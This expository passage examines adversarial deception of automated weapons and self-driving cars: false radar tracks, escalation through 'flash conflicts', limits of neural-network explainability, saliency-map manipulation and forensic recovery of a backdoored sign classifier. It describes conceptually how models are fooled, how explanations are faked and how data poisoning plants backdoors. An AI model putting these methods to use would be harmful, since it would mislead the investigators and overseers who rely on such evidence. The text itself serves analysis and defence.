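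According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence. But Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account explains more, because equipment fails regularly in war and the rules should have allowed for it. A Patriot system also misidentified a US Navy aircraft, whose pilot died after the Patriot crew received approval to fire. The AI Incident Database lists that case alongside The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

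In the Tornado case, a suitable flight path and silence in response to a query were enough for a false threat to pass through the engagement rules. An invented aircraft would be silent too, so an IFF query would not expose it. IFF can help distinguish friends from enemies, but it can't show whether an object exists. The battery's own radar is a better test of that, since a track that exists only in a message gives no echo.

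Cutting the battery off from the network would not have been safer. The battery had no direct voice or data link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. Shared tracks can therefore correct a battery's own mistakes as well as introduce false objects.

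Neither the Patriot shootings nor the incidents with false ships and aircraft described above involved an automated weapon firing at a deliberately injected object. People also took part in the decision to fire in both shootings. Air defences have fired at decoys, as Syrian batteries did at Israeli drones over Lebanon in 1982, but those drones were physical objects that gave real echoes. If a weapon did fire at an object that existed only in its data, the public might never learn of it, because the victim would not want to reveal the weakness and the attacker might want to use it again.

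### Could one false object start a conflict?

Vignard describes how automated systems could turn a single mistaken shot into a "flash conflict". She takes the idea from flash crashes in financial markets, where trading programs react to each other faster than people can intervene. The programs' interaction can cause harm even when each one follows its own rules correctly. She adds that an adversary could set off such a conflict deliberately through a cyber operation.

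One of her examples is a biology textbook that normally cost less than $40 and reached a price of more than $23 million on an online marketplace. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's, while the rival's program set its price slightly lower, at about 0.998 times the first seller's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price:

> 1.27 × 0.998 ≈ 1.27

At that rate, a price of $40 passes $23 million after about 56 rounds. The second program always set its price below its rival's, but prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If the second program had charged 0.75 times its rival's price, the product would have been about 0.95 and the price would have fallen.

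Military responses are harder to express as a single number, but a military exchange also grows only if each round of responses is larger than the last. One side's restraint can stop the growth, but only if it outweighs the other side's aggression.

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, explains why such failures could do great damage. Scharre measures the danger by how much harm an autonomous weapon could do before a person regains control. Copies of the same system may also make the same mistake in the same situation, so an error can affect a whole fleet at once. In a passage that Vignard quotes, he warns that enemies may exploit a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting a certain way. The Patriot, for example, identifies hostile missiles by fixed criteria, so an enemy could learn to predict its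 behaviour.

For a false object to start a flash conflict between two countries, several things have to happen without anyone stopping them:

- Country A's software accepts the object as real and hostile, and fires without a person's decision.
- A's fire hits something that belongs to country B, or B's software treats the launch itself as an attack.
- B's software also responds without a person's decision, and A's software treats that response as a new attack.
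- The responses do not shrink from round to round, and the whole exchange moves faster than officers on either side can halt it.

A false object can therefore set off an exchange of fire without human decisions only if both sides' weapons fire automatically. If only A's do, the false object causes one mistaken attack, and B's leaders decide how to respond. They may still choose war, but they have time to consider whether the attack was a mistake.

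The second condition usually isn't met when A fires an interceptor at an aircraft that does not exist, because the interceptor hits nothing and B has no damage to avenge. The danger is greater when A strikes the supposed source of an attack, such as a launcher falsely reported as the source. Software that strikes back across a network, as Snowden alleged MonsterMind would, also targets a supposed source. A false identity on a real aircraft could also lead A to destroy something that B values.

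Only A's first shot depends on the false object. After that, B's sensors correctly detect A's attack, and A's sensors correctly detect B's counterattack. Better detection could prevent the first mistake but could not end the exchange of fire once it had begun.

The comparison with markets is weakest on speed. Trading programs can respond to each other within a fraction of a second, while a missile may take minutes to arrive and a battery soon runs out of missiles, which gives people time to intervene between rounds. The argument is more convincing for cyber operations and for weapons facing each other at close range, which leave much less time. Vignard's examples of runaway interaction also come from markets rather than war.

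A formal requirement for human approval does not always break the loop. The Patriot crew decided to fire, but they had only a minute and little information beyond their own screen, which they had been trained to trust. If crews on both sides worked under those conditions and approved almost everything their systems recommended, the exchange could continue much like an automatic one, only more slowly.

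## Why a trained network is harder to interrogate than written code

After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet, the board of inquiry could read the criteria that had made the computer classify the aircraft as a missile, and could say how to narrow them. An investigator who wants to know why a neural network misread a stop sign cannot do the same, because nobody wrote criteria for the network to follow.

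Interrogating a failure means establishing why it happened, reproducing it, and showing that a repair prevents it. A network's mistake is often easy to reproduce but much harder to explain and repair.

### Two misread stop signs

Suppose a self-driving car uses a hand-written program that labels an object a stop sign if it has eight sides and at least 60 percent of its surface is red. Stickers lower a sign's red share from 70 to 55 percent, and the car drives past. An engineer runs the program on the recorded image, steps through the code line by line, and finds that the sign passes the test for eight sides but fails the one for red. The engineer lowers the minimum to 50 percent, confirms that the program now recognises the sign, and reruns older images to check whether the change has caused other mistakes.

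This program would read signs poorly, and an attacker could beat the new limit with more stickers. *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller, 2017) describes a similar weakness in a spam filter that blocks the phrase "cheap imported drugs" but misses "discounted imported drugs". Still, anyone who reads the rule can see why it failed and what else it will miss.

If a trained network labels the same sign a 45 mph limit, the engineer can replay the image, get the same wrong label, and record every number the network computes. But every multiplication and addition is correct, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

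In the simple classifier with 1,000 inputs, no single change or weight causes the decision to flip. An attacker's tiny changes each added 0.005 to the score and together moved it from −2 to +3. Undoing one of them lowers the score only to 2.995. To reverse the decision, an engineer has to undo more than 600 changes, and any 601 will do.

Changing a single weight is not a safe way to fix a misread sign, because the same weight helps the network recognise other signs. Engineers usually train the network further on examples that include altered signs, which changes many weights at once. The network may then read the sign correctly, but engineers have to retest it on everything it could read before.

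### Four difficulties

An investigator may struggle to find the cause of a network's error, explain it in terms people can understand, predict which other inputs will trigger errors, or prove that a repair works. Progress on one of these problems does not guarantee progress on the others.

An investigator who has the network can fairly easily find what in the picture caused the error. They can remove the stickers digitally, run the image again, and see whether the error goes away. Finding the cause inside the network is harder, because the effect is spread over many weights.

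Even a complete list of a trained network's weights would not explain its decision in a way an engineer or a court could use. In written code, the reason for a decision might be "The sign was only 55 percent red", which people can understand and dispute. A network may instead have responded to a faint texture that no word describes.

The hand-written program's other failures are easy to predict because it missed every octagon less than 60 percent red. A network's errors have no such clear boundary. Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti stickers fooled one sign classifier in two thirds of the laboratory photographs, and the team had to run the network to find out which ones.

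Proving that a repair works is hard because nobody can test every image. Each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image can take 256 levels, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The hand-written program can receive just as many images, but its two conditions sort them into four groups, and an engineer can reason about each group as a whole. In a common type of network, each unit is either active or inactive for a given image, so 1,000 units could sort the images into as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, a number with 302 digits.

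For some networks, verification software can prove that no change below a set size will alter the label the network gives one particular image. The proof doesn't cover other images or larger changes, such as those a sticker usually makes to part of an image.

### UNIDIR's claim that nobody can trace the output

In a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard makes the strong claim that a neural network's output is "too convoluted and complex to trace back" to find out why the system made its decision.

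Taken literally, this claim was already wrong in 2017, when attackers were tracing outputs back to individual pixels to compute the gradient for a white-box attack. The calculation runs backwards through the layers to every weight and pixel, and anyone with a copy of the network can do it quickly.

The claim is easier to defend if it is about reasons. The trace may contain millions of numbers, each describing the effect of one very small change, and none of them shows what the network mistook the sticker for. Buchanan and Miller wrote more cautiously in the same year that machine learning often hides why machines do what they do.

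Vignard also wrote that there was no way at the time to test, verify and validate that a neural network would perform as requested. Engineers do test networks, but the results are a reasonable guide only to performance on similar images, and a poor guide to performance on images an attacker has chosen. Her warning is most convincing for systems that keep learning after deployment, because the network in use may no longer match the one that passed the tests. An investigator cannot replay such a network's mistake unless someone saved a copy of the network as it was when the mistake happened.

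### Fragile patterns that predict the right label

A network may also have no internal fault to find. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

They define a feature as anything that can be measured in an image. In a task with two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to the image x:

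> useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero
>
> robust: the average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) is also above zero

If an attacker can shift any feature by 0.3, a feature whose average agreement with the right label is 1.0 falls to 0.7 and still points to that label, but one with an average of 0.1 falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both, because both improve accuracy on unaltered images.

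To test whether such fragile features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images very slightly so that a standard network gave each one a new, usually wrong, label. They then relabelled the images to match the network's labels, which made the collection look mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on this collection and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

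| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered to match a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered to match a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score about 10 percent. If every training picture of a dog carried the label "cat", a network that learned only what people see would call real dogs cats and score far below 10 percent. The network in the last row scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned something useful from changes that people can barely see.

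By this account, a network that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it may be doing what it was trained to do. The stickers may contain a pattern that accompanied speed limit signs in the training pictures. The engineers trained the network to be accurate on those pictures, and using the pattern would have improved its accuracy. This is an inference, since the experiment used faint digital changes, not stickers.

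Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that explanations of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation that leaves out the fragile patterns is easier to understand but omits part of what causes the network's output.

The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that do not use these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also questions how real the patterns are. It compares ordinary training on labelled pictures with three methods that learn from unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on images containing robust features kept at least 79 percent of their normal accuracy with every method. With fragile features, they kept 31 percent under the least successful method.

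Li and colleagues therefore describe the fragile patterns as shortcuts that work mainly for one kind of training. This weakens the claim that the patterns are real properties of the objects in the pictures. The objection matters less to someone investigating a sign classifier, because engineers usually train sign classifiers on labelled pictures, and the shortcuts work for that kind of training.

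### Features that share neurons

A newer account attributes the weakness to how networks store what they learn. Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a neuron. In this account, the network represents a feature, such as redness, through a combination of neuron values. It can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is called superposition. Sharing causes little trouble with ordinary images because each contains only a few of the features.

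An attacker can exploit the overlaps between features. Suppose the feature for a speed limit sign overlaps slightly with 100 unrelated features, and each one that is weakly active adds 0.02 to it. An ordinary image weakly activates five of them, which adds only 0.1, and the network filters that out because it is below a threshold of 0.5. An attacker who weakly activates all 100 adds 2, so the network registers a speed limit sign. Many small effects add up here, as they do in the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

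*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that very small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition increased, meaning that more features shared neurons, but left open how much this explains vulnerability in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the tests to small networks with 20 neurons for 100 features. More sharing generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them on adversarial examples reduced both the sharing and the vulnerability. The one exception was a temporary fall in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

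In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the account's predictions in more detail. When a small network had enough room to store each class separately, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When classes had to share room, the researchers could calculate the best attack from the overlaps, and a standard search found very similar attacks.

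Sharing may also explain why an attack designed for one network can work on another. Attacks on one small network worked on another in 5 percent of cases when the training data allowed the two networks to arrange their features differently, and in 98 percent when the data forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence is weaker for networks that classify real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to sort photographs into ten classes, and forced them to summarise each image in a few numbers before choosing a label. They then compared an attack's predicted side effects on the other labels with its actual ones. With two numbers, the correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match, but with ten it was only 0.16. The two-number networks labelled 58.7 percent of ordinary images correctly, which is too inaccurate for a car, compared with 89.3 percent for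 the ten-number networks.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause adversarial examples on its own, but that other causes are possible. Their explanation is also compatible with the theory of fragile patterns. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network could learn something useful from the altered images in the relabelling experiment because those images activated combinations of features that networks really use.

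An investigator faces a different problem under each account. If the network relied on a fragile pattern, there may be no name for the pattern that caused the error. If the network's features share neurons, correcting one error can disturb other features that use the same neurons.

### Saliency maps

The best-known tool for explaining a vision model is the saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel. Other methods average several gradients or pass relevance scores back through the layers. If a model misread a stop sign that had stickers on it, an investigator would hope to see the stickers highlighted.

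*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a convincing map may have little to do with the network. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. They looked plausible because people expect the important pixels to lie along an object's outline.

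In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided BackProp maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the answer. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Passing them shows that a map depends on the network, but not that it identifies the right cause.

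*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same tests to saliency maps for object detectors, which are closer to the software in a car. A method that fails these tests can't help explain why a particular detector missed a sign.

### Changing the explanation but not the answer

Maps that pass these tests can still mislead if someone alters the image on purpose. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would produce a map of their choice without changing the network's answer. The search minimises:

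> ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The function h gives the saliency map, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants, and g gives the network's output. The first term is small when the new map matches hᵗ, and the second is small when the output stays the same. The weight γ sets the balance between them.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six ways of making explanation maps, using 100 images for each. They could give a picture of a dog the map from a picture of a cat. The altered maps closely resembled the ones they were meant to copy, and the network's classification never changed. In one demonstration, the map displayed the message that the explanation had been manipulated.

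This is possible because a gradient measures slope, and slope can change abruptly where the output hardly changes. A small step across the ridge of a roof barely changes the height but reverses the direction of the slope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the same explanation for common networks, whose output consists of flat pieces that meet at edges.

Smoothing the network's edges while computing the map largely restored the original maps. Even when the attacker knew about the smoothing, smoothed maps were harder, though not impossible, to manipulate.

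The original attack needed full access to the network. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) reports a single-step attack that changed maps for two standard image classifiers using only their predictions and explanations.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) extended the attack to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In one example, the model still recognised a bench, but the heatmap moved away from it. They describe the effect as consistent, but their measurements vary. They scored the overlap between the most highlighted areas before and after the attack from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.45 to 0.55 on one collection of photographs and 0.73 to 0.87 on another. For two areas of equal size, a score of 0.5 means they still share two thirds of their surface. They also claim in the introduction that the attack needs no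 access to the model's parameters or design, but the attack uses the model's gradients.

All these attacks altered digital images and left the network's answer unchanged. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign wants to change the answer, and none of the four studies shows that a printed pattern can do that while also making the heatmap highlight an unrelated part of the scene. They do show that a heatmap alone is weak evidence, especially if an adversary could have altered the image. Covering the sticker and rerunning the network is a better test of whether the sticker caused the error.

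### Reasons a model gives in words

A vision-language model can explain its answer in plain language, but the explanation is another output of the same network. It may describe the picture accurately without having influenced the answer, or it may be wrong about both the picture and the cause of the answer.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, point out that vision-language models can reach correct answers through steps that do not match the image, or describe the image correctly and still give a wrong answer. Their check splits a model's reasoning into steps and uses other vision-language models to judge whether each description fits the image. Having the model regenerate the failed steps reduced these errors without making its final answers less accurate. However, the check does not show whether an accurate description caused the answer.

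*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examined models that include visual information in their reasoning, and found that this information was often insufficient to support the answer or even irrelevant to it. The study proposes training models so that the visual evidence alone is enough to produce the correct answer. Its tests suggest that this helps, but a model in a car would need the same kind of training before its reasons deserved more trust.

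An investigator should therefore test a model's stated reasons. If a model's output gives a sign as the reason it drove on, the investigator can remove the sign and run the model again. Burbano and colleagues made this comparison with their small robotic car, and GPT-4o rarely gave the wrong command without the sign. This is good evidence that the sign caused the error, regardless of the model's stated reasons.

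*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) studies whether models' stated reasoning is faithful. In its procedure, a model first explains its choice, mentioning only the relevant objects, and then answers in a separate step. The explanation stays in the model's input, so it could influence the answer, but the order alone does not show that it did.

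### When written code is no easier

A stored network gives investigators some advantages that much conventional software lacks. They can rerun it thousands of times with small changes to the image. They can also use its gradient to measure how sensitive the output is to every input at once, whereas a program built from thousands of separate conditions has no gradient that covers them all.

Running a network twice on the same input can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and parallel processors may add them in a different order each time. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 does not give exactly the same result as 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A difference this small changes a label only if two labels have almost equal scores, and engineers can usually make the order the same every time. Vision-language models often generate words partly at random, so an exact replay also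 requires the same random numbers.

Large conventional programs can be much harder to replay. Before the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada, alarm software at an Ohio electricity company stopped working without the operators knowing. The fault occurred only when two processes wrote to the same data at almost the same moment. The manufacturer's engineers took about eight weeks to find it, and had to slow the program down to reproduce it.

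Some disputes over whether written code caused a failure are never settled. After complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, NASA engineers examined the throttle software for US regulators. They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause but could not rule one out. Both sides in a 2013 Oklahoma trial had access to the code. The plaintiffs' software expert testified that he had found defects that could cause sudden acceleration, and the jury found Toyota liable. Toyota disputed that its software was to blame.

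Systems with several computers add uncertainty because their behaviour can depend on the order in which messages arrive. An air-defence network or a group of cars that share sensor data would have this problem even without a trained model.

A trained network is hard to interrogate mainly because of how many parameters it has and how their effects combine. Training does not always make a model opaque. A program can learn a short list of conditions from examples, and a person can read that list like any other rule.

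Networks are therefore not uniquely hard to explain. Large programs often are too, because their faults are hard to find. But once the engineers had found the fault in the alarm software, they could describe it in a sentence, predict when it would recur, and write a correction. Finding the weights that contributed most to a misread sign would not let them do any of this, so a network may remain hard to explain even after an investigator has located every number involved.

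### What researchers can see inside vision models

Some researchers have recently tried to turn those numbers into features people can examine. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. It is meant to separate features that share neurons.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and counted the active features for 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, while images altered by a strong attack with many small steps activated 351. The increase fits the theory that attackers exploit overlaps between features. But images altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so a normal count does not rule out an attack.

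Sparse autoencoders also reproduced the layers of attack-resistant versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less sharing. This evidence is indirect because nobody can yet directly measure superposition in a network of this kind or change it at will.

An investigator could use this tool on a misread stop sign by comparing the features that are active with and without the stickers, switching off those that differ, and checking whether the right label returns. This could locate the cause inside the network, and the investigator could describe it in human terms if the features matched something recognisable. However, Gorton and Lewis used the tool to compare groups of images and networks, not to explain single errors. A sparse autoencoder also reproduces a layer only approximately, so it may miss part of the cause.

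Using only the weights of a classifier's last layer, Stevinson and colleagues predicted how an attack aimed at one label would affect the scores of others. In one example, an attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". Both effects followed from overlaps between the classes, although a person would see no connection between the mistake and horses or ships. The predictions became much less accurate when the network had more room to store the classes. The method also does not identify which stickers will fool a camera.

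Engineers can also design a network to be easier to examine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show which patches of an image its answer depends on. Its maps of these patches changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights, so it passed the test that Guided BackProp had failed. Such a map may show that the answer depended on the sticker, but it does not explain why the sticker led the network to answer "speed limit sign".

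These studies used research models and ordinary photographs, not the software of a production car or a weapon. Using sparse autoencoders or gradients also requires access to the network's internal values, which usually only the manufacturer has.

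## Investigating an incident and assigning responsibility

Suppose a driverless taxi passes a stop sign without slowing and hits a van. The next morning an investigator finds glue marks on the sign and suspects that someone tricked the car's camera. To test this, the investigator needs the camera's images, the exact version of the model that processed them, the car's internal messages and the object that misled it. All of these can disappear within hours or weeks, and the company behind the car controls most of them.

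### What disappears, and how

| Evidence | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | What the software received | The computer overwrites it or keeps only a compressed copy |
| Exact model version | Whether the same input causes the same error | An update replaces it |
| Network and system logs | Which messages arrived, and when | Storage fills up, or the system keeps only summaries |
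| The physical object | Whether a pattern caused the error | Someone peels off the sticker or switches off the projector |
| A weapon's onboard computer | What the weapon identified as its target | The weapon explodes |

Raw images take up a lot of storage. The small robots in the projected-lane tests by Nguyen and colleagues record 30 images a second at 640 by 480 pixels. Without compression, that is about 28 megabytes a second, or 100 gigabytes an hour, and a full-size car has several larger cameras. Compression can alter fine detail, so a compressed copy may not reproduce the error. The investigator also needs the software that prepares each image for the network. On the small robots, it discards the top half of the image and shrinks the rest to 224 by 224 pixels.

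Even data that a car has saved can be hard to obtain. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019 involving Tesla's Autopilot, lawyers for the victims sought a detailed record of the crash that Tesla said it did not have. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert working for the lawyers had recovered the record from the car's computer. The car had sent the record to Tesla within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla denied deliberately withholding the data. An investigator looking for a deception would need the same kind of record, although nobody had deceived the car in this case.

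Physical evidence may not remain at the scene. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes an attack that uses patterns on the T-shirts of several pedestrians, who can end it at any moment by moving apart and take the patterns with them. A loitering munition usually destroys its own camera and computer when it strikes, so its images generally survive only if it transmitted them first. The explosion may also destroy the pattern that misled it, and the wreckage may lie in territory held by the people who placed the pattern.

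Network evidence is often incomplete because many systems store only the features of each flow and discard the packets. An investigator can then see that a suspicious flow contained 800 bytes but cannot read them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first, starting with the computer's memory and then moving on to logs, the stored model and its training records. Access to this evidence varies. A manufacturer can examine everything, a taxi company may have logs but not the model's parameters, and a regulator may see only the inputs and outputs. Companies have no standard procedure for handing over the rest.

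Outsiders also have no established way to confirm which version of a model was running. If the manufacturer has quietly updated it, investigators who repeat the test will be testing a different model. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing hashes can show that a copy in the laboratory matches the one in the car, but it can't recreate a model that nobody saved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their scheme with an imaginary case at a financial firm and have not tested it on a real incident.

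### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

A deceived car's logs can look normal because every part of the software worked as designed. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that false objects made safety controllers brake late, make needless emergency stops or switch back and forth between responses. The controllers met their specification, but their designers had assumed stable incoming data.

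Accidental errors can leave the same record as an attack. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, cite a Tesla that braked hard because Autopilot had recognised a stop sign in a picture on a roadside billboard. The log would look much the same if an attacker had designed the billboard. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts how the labels changed before the fatal Uber crash. Those changes were also accidental, but a partly successful adversarial patch can make labels flicker in the same way.

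Nguyen and colleagues suggest telling attacks apart by their effects on steering, processing time and frame rate. Flooding the system with data, for example, cut the frame rate but barely affected the steering. However, projected lane lines and overwritten steering commands look alike by these measures. An investigator could distinguish them by comparing the network's output with the commands that reached the motors. If they differ, something changed the commands after they left the network. If they match, the cause lies in the network or in what it received.

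An investigator who has the images, the model and the sticker can test whether the sticker caused the model to misread the sign. Suppose the model misreads the sign in 80 of 100 images with the sticker, in 3 when the sticker is digitally removed, and in 6 when a random pattern of the same size and colours replaces it. The sticker then caused most of the errors, and its particular design mattered. If the random pattern had caused 75 errors, ordinary graffiti of similar size and colours could probably have had the same effect.

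Even the first result would not prove intent, because an ordinary striped fence can distort a car's distance estimates. The second would not rule intent out, since McAfee's strip of black tape was deliberate but needed no computed pattern. Establishing intent takes ordinary police work, such as looking for design files, purchases and witnesses. *FALC* (2026) reports that researchers have not yet evaluated heatmaps and similar explanations as forensic evidence, so they are a doubtful substitute.

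### Copying the model out of memory

If nobody saved the model, an investigator may still be able to copy it from the device's memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that takes snapshots of the main memory and the graphics processor's memory. The tool finds the model in the snapshots, follows the model's internal references to each layer's parameters, and rebuilds it on a laboratory computer.

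The team tested the tool on 30 combinations of model and software version, including traffic-sign classifiers with up to 94.6 million parameters. It recovered every parameter in all 30, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took from just over a minute to almost six hours.

The team also staged an investigation into a car that misread a sign. In the scenario, the car's classifier keeps learning after the car is sold, and an attacker poisons its training data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose when a particular mark appears. A published test that used only the model's answers missed the backdoor in all 24 poisoned models and took 41 to 58 hours per model. A test that used the recovered parameters found all 24 backdoors in about an hour and a half each, not counting recovery, but also wrongly flagged four other labels.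 The paper reports 32 correct detections in its text but lists only 24 poisoned models in its results.

Another experiment showed why investigators need the right version of a model. The team saved copies of two models every five minutes during training. In the last copies saved before the poisoning began, the mark almost never worked. In the next copies, it worked about 98 percent of the time on one model and every time on the other. The backdoors remained after the training data were clean again, so a later copy would still show that an attack had happened, but not when.

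These tests used ordinary computers in a laboratory. The method needs a complete snapshot of a running machine, and a car that loses power in a crash also loses the contents of its working memory. Manufacturers can also keep models in protected memory that is hard to copy. But cars that each learn separately are probably uncommon. If a carmaker sends the same model to many cars, an archived copy would work just as well, provided the company kept one and released it. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, 2026) presented a later tool for proprietary models that combine public and custom components.

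In the taxi case, investigators could use the recovered model to rerun the images with and without the sticker. This would be more useful than searching the model for backdoors, which would not explain the incident because a sticker can fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The memory snapshot may contain the image that the network was processing.

### Replaying the accident

Feng and colleagues look for the cause of a crash by replaying it in a simulator and making small changes until it no longer happens. Their method has four steps:

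1. Rebuild the accident from the recorded positions of the car and the objects around it.
2. Change the surroundings as little as possible, for example by removing one vehicle, until the accident disappears. This identifies the object that triggered it.
3. Compare the internal messages from the two runs to find which part of the software diverged first.
4. Restore the original surroundings and change that part's settings until the accident disappears again.

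In one case, a research driving system called LAV stopped suddenly on a roundabout. Removing a red truck ahead prevented the stop. The truck shared some visual features with a red traffic light, so a network estimated a probability of about 0.2 that the car needed to brake, and LAV was set to brake above 0.1. Raising this threshold to 0.5 let the car continue, while raising its maximum speed made no difference.

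The team tested the method on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving LAV and Baidu's Apollo. The method found a responsible setting for ten of the types. The other two, which accounted for seven accidents, arose because the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and the third step ruled out 85.8 percent of them on average. Without that step, a simple search found no answer in 12 hours.

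Finding a setting that prevents one crash does not fully explain or repair the error. A network that labels a truck as a possible red light will still do so after an engineer raises the limit. The researchers checked their changes on 200 slightly varied scenarios and found no new hazards, but they say a person still has to work out why each accident happened. For an end-to-end planner, the method can identify the triggering object but not the faulty part of the software.

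The replay would also leave out a sticker on a stop sign. The recordings average about 30 megabytes for 30 seconds, far too little for raw video, and the replay relies on the positions of objects. The simulator would draw a clean stop sign in the right place, and the taxi might stop. The investigator would have to add the sticker, using a photograph or the original. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies generally treat their real crash data as proprietary.

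### What cars must record and report

Vehicle rules require several kinds of records, but most are designed to explain how a car moved or who was in control.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder standards (US, EU and UN) | Speed, braking and similar readings from the seconds around a crash | Images and detected objects |
| US federal crash-reporting order | A manufacturer's report on certain crashes | Sensor data, and deceptions that cause no crash |
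| California law on autonomous vehicles | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | The model, and deceptions that cause no collision |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | The times of events such as switching on, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres, with the software version | Images, detected objects and a copy of the software |
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | A forensic capability for analysing cyberattacks | A list of the data to keep |

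The United States doesn't require crash recorders in ordinary cars but sets standards for those that carmakers install. These recorders have traditionally saved data from the five seconds before a crash. A federal rule adopted in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds but gives manufacturers time to comply. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024. A recorder typically saves its data only if an airbag inflates or the car's speed changes abruptly, so a taxi that ran the stop sign without hitting anything would leave no such record.

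The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and level 2 systems since 2021, though amendments in 2025 relaxed some deadlines and thresholds. NHTSA had received 419 reports by 15 January 2023, 263 of them about level 2 cars, according to Gao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*. Such reports can reveal a cluster of crashes at one junction, but they would miss an attack in which a rival sent a car down the wrong street without causing a crash.

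California law comes closest to preserving what an investigator needs. It requires a separate device that stores the automated system's sensor data in a read-only format. This data should include camera images if the system uses cameras, but the investigator would still need the model.

The UN regulations apply in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. Regulation 157 lets an investigator identify the software in use at the time of an event. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to keep a register of software versions with data for checking their integrity. Together, the two regulations could help prove that an archived copy matches the software the vehicle was running, though neither guarantees that an outside investigator will get that copy. The UN's vehicle forum has also been preparing a broader regulation on automated driving, which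 it plans to adopt in 2026. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-related events in service.

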